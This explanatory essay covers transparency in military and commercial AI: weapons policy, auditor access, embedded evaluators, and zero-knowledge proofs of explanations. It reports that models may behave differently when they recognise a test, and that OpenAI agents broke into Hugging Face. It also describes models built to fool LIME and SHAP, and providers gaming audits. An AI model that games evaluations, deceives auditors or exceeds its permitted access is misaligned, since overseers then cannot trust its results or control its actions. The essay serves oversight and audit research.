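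The directive is also easy to mistake for a stricter rule. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". It required senior officials to review most proposed autonomous weapons but exempted some kinds, such as cyber weapons. The 2023 version kept the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for not applying to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and called for transparent reviews and limited waivers.

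The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. If a police force used a military recognition aid to watch a border, the exemption would not cover that use. While a system is exempt, the people it affects have no rights under the Act, although national law and the law of armed conflict still apply.

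### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 directive stayed in force throughout 2025, but the Pentagon reduced its capacity for independent checks. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half, to 46 people. That office oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. The cut leaves fewer people with time to inspect AI models, which makes any right to inspect them less useful.

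President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) reports that it replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. That Biden-era guidance had required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI and follow minimum practices for managing the risks. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026), the new memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 text.

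It is unclear what the update should change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them, and says that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters for transparency because it determines which systems get a senior review. Laws passed in December 2023 and December 2024 require the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about changes to the directive, and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

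The public has less information. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. The revised text foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since one concerns the future and the other the present, but citizens can't compare them properly because the newest publicly available version of the doctrine dates from 2018, even though the document is unclassified.

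The military may have good reasons for withholding some passages of its targeting doctrine, but it is harder to see why the general principles need protection when the military let people read earlier editions online. The Pentagon described itself in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* as committed to being a "transparent global leader" on the military use of AI. Publishing an edited version of the doctrine would be a fairly easy way to act on that commitment.

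### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, describes the use of AI systems whose workings are hard to understand inside national security agencies whose work is mostly secret. Both the opacity of the systems and the secrecy of the agencies make it harder to establish whether the government is acting lawfully and competently, and to hold someone responsible when it isn't.

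Secrecy and model complexity are separate obstacles to transparency, so removing one leaves the other in place. If the army replaced the recognition model with a short decision tree, a tester could follow every step, but voters still wouldn't know where the army used it. If the army published everything about its operations but kept a large neural network, the reason for a particular label might still be unclear. In practice, a legislator with a security clearance can ask about the programme but may not understand the model, and a university researcher who could understand it isn't allowed to see it.

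Deeks proposes that Congress regulate high-risk uses of AI in national security along the lines of the American law on covert action, which covers operations abroad in which the government hides its role. Under that law, the president must approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees or, in exceptional cases, a small group of congressional leaders. The president can't authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. A similar law for AI would ensure that a named person approved each high-risk use and that a group of outsiders knew about it, without revealing anything to an opponent. Deeks also looks to checks inside the government, including a larger role for agency lawyers, and to pressure from allies and technology companies.

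The proposal deals better with institutional secrecy than with the opacity of the model. A committee that receives a notice learns that a system exists but can't tell from the notice whether its error rates are credible, and members can't discuss their doubts in public. The committee would need technical staff with security clearances who could question the testers. Covert operations are also few compared with the possible uses of AI, and developers may update a model every month. A workable law would therefore need to require approval for a type of use, such as recommending targets in populated areas, and a new notice when tests show that an update has substantially changed the error rates.

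### When the contractor keeps the secret

Even the military may be unable to find out how a system it has bought was made. The company that built the recognition aid might refuse to hand over its training data because a rival could learn from it. The tester could still run the aid on her own pictures, but she couldn't tell whether some of them were also in the training data, and that overlap would make the results look too good. The legal reviewer couldn't find out whether the company trained the aid on the civilian vehicles common in the area. If the company started from another firm's model, it may not know what that model was trained on either.

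American procurement rules can leave the military with limited rights to the software it buys. Broadly, the government gets wide rights to software developed entirely with its own money and much narrower rights to software developed at private expense. It usually buys commercial software under the same licence as other customers. The military has had similar trouble with other equipment. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that limited access to technical data had left the military heavily dependent on contractors to repair the F-35 fighter.

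The memorandum of June 2026 focuses on who controls a system. Mondaq reports that contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that national security agencies rely on. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes a White House statement that adds the words "without prior approval", which would let a company repair a fault once an official had agreed. To decide whether to approve a change to the aid, the official would have to know what it does, so control is of limited use without access to test results and documentation.

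A public dispute with Anthropic concerned contract terms on how the military could use the company's model, rather than what it could learn about it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the government tried to stop federal agencies from using its model and to label the company a supply chain risk. The dispute shows how hard such terms are to settle once a military relies on a supplier.

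A contractor may legitimately fear that the government will pass its methods to a competitor. That fear justifies a confidentiality agreement, or requiring testers to examine the data on the company's premises, but not denying them access. The best time to secure access is before the military chooses a supplier, while several companies still want the contract.

### How far the case for secrecy goes

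Armed forces can reasonably claim that some details of the recognition aid must stay secret. If they published the weights and recorded failures, soldiers might have to rely on a model that the opponent understood better than they did until a replacement was ready. The claim is weaker for information about who approves a system, how the military investigates mistakes and how many civilians it has harmed, because this doesn't help anyone avoid a sensor.

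It is an even weaker reason to withhold information from operators, testers and cleared overseers. If the aid works badly in fog, an opponent who moves in fog may learn this from experience. Keeping the weakness from the army's own operators would then hide it from the people who could compensate for it. An army also can't know how well its secrets protect the aid unless testers with full knowledge of the aid have tried to defeat it.

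Sharing information with insiders carries a risk. In 2023, American investigators found that a young member of the Air National Guard had posted hundreds of classified documents online. The leak is a good reason to give each person only the layer she needs. An operator doesn't need the weights, and a legislator doesn't need the exact position of each drone. But a tester can't do her job without the weights.

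Very little public evidence shows how much explanations help an opponent in war. No well-documented public case appears to show an opponent defeating a deployed military system by using explanations of its outputs. The military would have reasons to hide such a case, and the opponent might hide it too. Under military doctrine, commanders may leave some enemy frequencies, called "guarded" frequencies, unjammed because listening to them is more valuable than jamming them. An opponent who had found a weakness in such a system might similarly wait to use it.

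People can also defeat such systems without being given any explanations. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book on military AI, describes an American trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot's software to recognise Marines walking around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded by using improvised disguises and unusual ways of moving. An army could measure how much explanations help people evade detection by repeating such a trial with two teams. One team would receive only the aid's labels, the other would receive its labels and explanations, and the army would count how many members of each team got past.

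## Deeper access for auditors and proofs without publication

An applicant who is refused a loan has to trust that the lender's reasons describe the model it used to assess her. A dishonest lender could calculate the reasons from a harmless second model that it doesn't use for decisions. It could also build a single model that discriminates against real applicants but appears harmless when explanation software analyses it.

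Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the single-model deception in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using the explanation software of the time. LIME and SHAP give a model artificial variations of a case, which often look unlike real data. The researchers built models that judged real cases only by race or gender but ignored both for artificial ones. In the simpler version of the test, LIME named an irrelevant or harmless feature as the main reason for every case in two crime datasets and for 91% of cases in a German loan dataset. SHAP was harder to fool. The deception worked on 84% to 100% of cases, but the disguised models matched the original biased ones on only 75% to 91% of decisions.

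Researchers have since proposed defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). The earlier result is still a warning because the explanation software ran correctly but gave the wrong reason, and an applicant could not have detected this from her own report. A lender that won't publish its model can let an auditor examine it, or use cryptography to prove some facts about it.

### What the public sees and who sees more

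British public bodies describe their algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021. Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 briefly explains in plain language what a tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 covers who is responsible, what data the tool uses, how people review its output, how well it performs and what risks the organisation found. Anyone can read both tiers, which differ in their level of detail. The standard doesn't require an organisation to publish code or weights.

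The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal directly with the public. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. The exemptions broadly follow the grounds for refusing a freedom-of-information request, such as national security, law enforcement and commercial confidentiality. An organisation that looks for fraud can leave out details that would help a fraudster and publish the rest. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by that January. Departments have added more since, but nobody outside government can calculate a compliance rate because there is no public count of the tools that qualify.

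California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises the risk assessment and states how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

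Under this rule, a reader can see that something is missing but can't check the stated reason. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. There are no official figures on how often developers redact. The state's first annual summaries, due from January 2027, will cover safety incidents and whistleblower reports, not redactions.

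The EU's AI Act has more layers of access. As *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains, a company that supplies a general-purpose model must give the firms building on it a description of the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the data used to develop it. For high-risk systems, authorities can obtain documentation, datasets and sometimes source code, though the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems. The authorities' staff must keep trade secrets confidential, much as a court does when it privately weighs a credit agency's secrets against an applicant's rights.

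### What an auditor can learn

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to examine the model itself and learn how the company built, tested and deployed it, as well as send it queries. The table applies these kinds of access to the lender.

| Access | What the auditor could do | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex or postcode | A rule that affects few people, or a model that behaves differently in tests |
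| The model itself | Read the weights and search for inputs on which the model fails | Whether the lender really uses this model |
| Documents and staff | Trace the training data and find out which failures the lender already knew about | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned |

Queries need little cooperation from the company, so journalists and researchers can often use them. But an auditor who sends 1,000 random applications has a 37% chance of never triggering a hidden rule that affects one application in 1,000. Queries are also a poor way to check explanations, because an auditor would have to collect many decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. Research cited in *ExpProof*, a 2025 paper on proving explanations, found this hard to do reliably.

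Internal access to the loan model lets the auditor see the whole rule by reading five numbers. She can't read a large network that way, but she can use its gradients to search for failures instead of guessing. She can also retrain a copy slightly to check for abilities that the network normally refuses to use.

Later work has strengthened the case against relying on queries. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A language model may therefore pass a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. To investigate this, an evaluator needs training records and examples of the model's ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in October 2026 that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and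 infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

More access also means more material to read, so an auditor with full access but too little time may still miss an important document. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

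### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator but acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for access, reporting or funding.

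In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which it describes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report in this tier. The second tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, and the third adds the access METR received.

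In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams use them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
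| Staff | Can share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; contact with others goes through OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

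The blogger thezvi quotes another limit in Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The limit protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could keep an employee's accurate warning out of a report.

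ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes different tasks for the other assessors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers object that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Thezvi welcomes the programme but argues it does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion is fair on the published terms, since employees don't normally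 need permission to discuss their work with a colleague.

### Independence and leaks

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can reward a mild report with more work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two firms also had a joint business group before the evaluation began, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

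METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't refuse its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

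Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them say they were dismissed over their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible colleagues, but its list of recipients does not include private evaluators.

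Every additional person with access can leak information, deliberately or by accident. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

These precautions are sensible, but they can hide evidence. One news site attributed the less readable reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a change in the model's design. An evaluator who couldn't see the architecture would struggle to check such a claim. Anthropic says it generally tries to share the architecture when an investigation really needs it, but Anthropic itself decides whether to share it.

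The public has to rely on what evaluators are free to report and choose to report. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. If METR objects, readers learn that the two sides disagree but can't judge who is right. They face the same problem when legislators oversee classified military systems. A court can sometimes order a company to produce evidence that a voluntary evaluator would never see. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

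### How a proof can replace publication

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The lender could use one to prove to the applicant that her decision and explanation came from the same hidden model, in four steps:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short code calculated from the weights and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the lender can't later find different weights that match it.
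2. The applicant submits her details. The lender calculates the decision and the explanation.
3. The lender's software produces a proof that both results follow from her details and the committed weights.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment. It never receives the weights.

The secret random number stops an outsider from identifying the model by trying every possibility. The loan model has five weights, counting the constant. If an outsider knew that each lay between −2 and 2 and had one decimal place, only about 116 million models would be possible. If the code were calculated without the random number, he could compute it for each of these models and find the match within minutes.

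A calculation can be checked without repeating all of it. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a point picked at random from a billion has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the difference. Many proof systems turn a calculation into equations about more complicated curves and test these at random points. Additional random values hide the private numbers.

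Everyone also has to see the same commitment. If the lender privately sent each applicant a different commitment, it could use a different model for each, and every proof would still pass.

### ExpProof and larger models

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for LIME, called *ExpProof*. The lender commits to the model's weights, while the architecture is public. LIME uses random variations of a case, so a dishonest lender could keep generating them until some produced a convenient explanation. ExpProof prevents this by deriving the variations from two random numbers, one from the applicant and one that the lender has already committed to, so neither side can choose them.

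The software then proves the model's answer for every variation. To save time, it proves only that the linear model in the explanation fits those answers almost as well as possible, instead of repeating LIME's search for the best fit.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 300 variations per explanation. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights, and their random forests had five or six trees. For the networks, a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, and each proof was at most 13 kilobytes. Converting the weights to a form the proof software could use lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

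Proving an explanation took 1.17 minutes with standard LIME and 4.85 minutes with a version that first looks for the nearest case with a different decision. At 1.5 minutes per explanation, one server could prove 960 a day. That might be enough for a small lender, but not for a bank that screens every card payment.

Newer systems can prove the output of much larger models, but usually without an explanation. The table gives figures for two of them, zkLLM and zkPyTorch, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The researchers used different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide.

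| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | Under 1,000 weights | One decision and its explanation | Up to 1.5 minutes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One run on 2,048 tokens | Under 15 minutes |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion weights | One token | 2.5 minutes |

At zkPyTorch's speed, proving a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. zkLLM would take about 32 hours to prove a LIME explanation with 300 variations on the smaller of its two models, if it proved the variations one after another. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product, and concluded that the proofs require too much computation to be used for the largest models.

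Researchers are trying to reduce that burden by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and reports a test on a model with 70 billion weights, though the test was run only once. Sampling weakens the guarantee. If a system checked 8 of 80 layers at random, it would have only a 10% chance of catching a provider that had altered one layer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that is much faster than zkLLM, with checks that take about 12 milliseconds. But it relies on assumptions about how models behave rather than on standard cryptography. Each proof also includes some of the weights, so the method would not suit a lender that wanted to keep all of them secret.

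### What a proof leaves open

ExpProof prevents the lender from explaining a decision with a different model from the one that made it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop the lender from committing to a model that discriminates but gives harmless-looking explanations. The lender could use the kind of model that Slack and colleagues built, run LIME correctly and produce a valid proof of a misleading explanation.

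A lender can prove some facts about fairness separately. *FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness score for a hidden model, but anyone who checks the proof learns the model's architecture. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes proofs that would let bank supervisors check lending statistics against agreed limits. Its working version lacks the separate commitment to the weights that its design requires. Someone also has to choose the measure and the data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that a provider that knows the test data in advance can pass a proven audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on fresh data. The auditor should therefore use independent data that the provider hasn't seen.

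Proofs about training could help expose a model deliberately built to deceive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which a provider proves that its committed weights came from committed training data. Auditors can then request further checks on the weights and data without seeing them. But according to the survey, proofs of training are much harder than proofs of a single output. Even a valid proof of training would not show that the training data was accurate or unbiased.

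A correct proof also doesn't make an explanation useful. The lender could prove that a list of 20 coefficients is correct when the applicant can't interpret them, or explain a decision calculated from the wrong income.

A proof also does not stop the explanation from revealing information about the model. ExpProof guarantees only that the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the decisions and explanations already reveal. If the lender proved the applicant's exact contributions, an outsider could still divide them by her inputs to recover the loan model's weights, and he could use the proof to confirm that the numbers were genuine. A proof leaves open all five paths by which outsiders obtain explanations, so the lender should decide how much detail is safe before proving anything.

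Auditors and proofs can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An auditor could examine the lender's model with full access, test it on data the lender had never seen, and sign the commitment to it. Each applicant could then use a proof to check that the audited model had decided her application, which the auditor can't guarantee once the audit ends. The lender would need a new commitment and at least a partial audit whenever it changed the model. The applicant would still have to trust the auditor's judgement that the model was fair.
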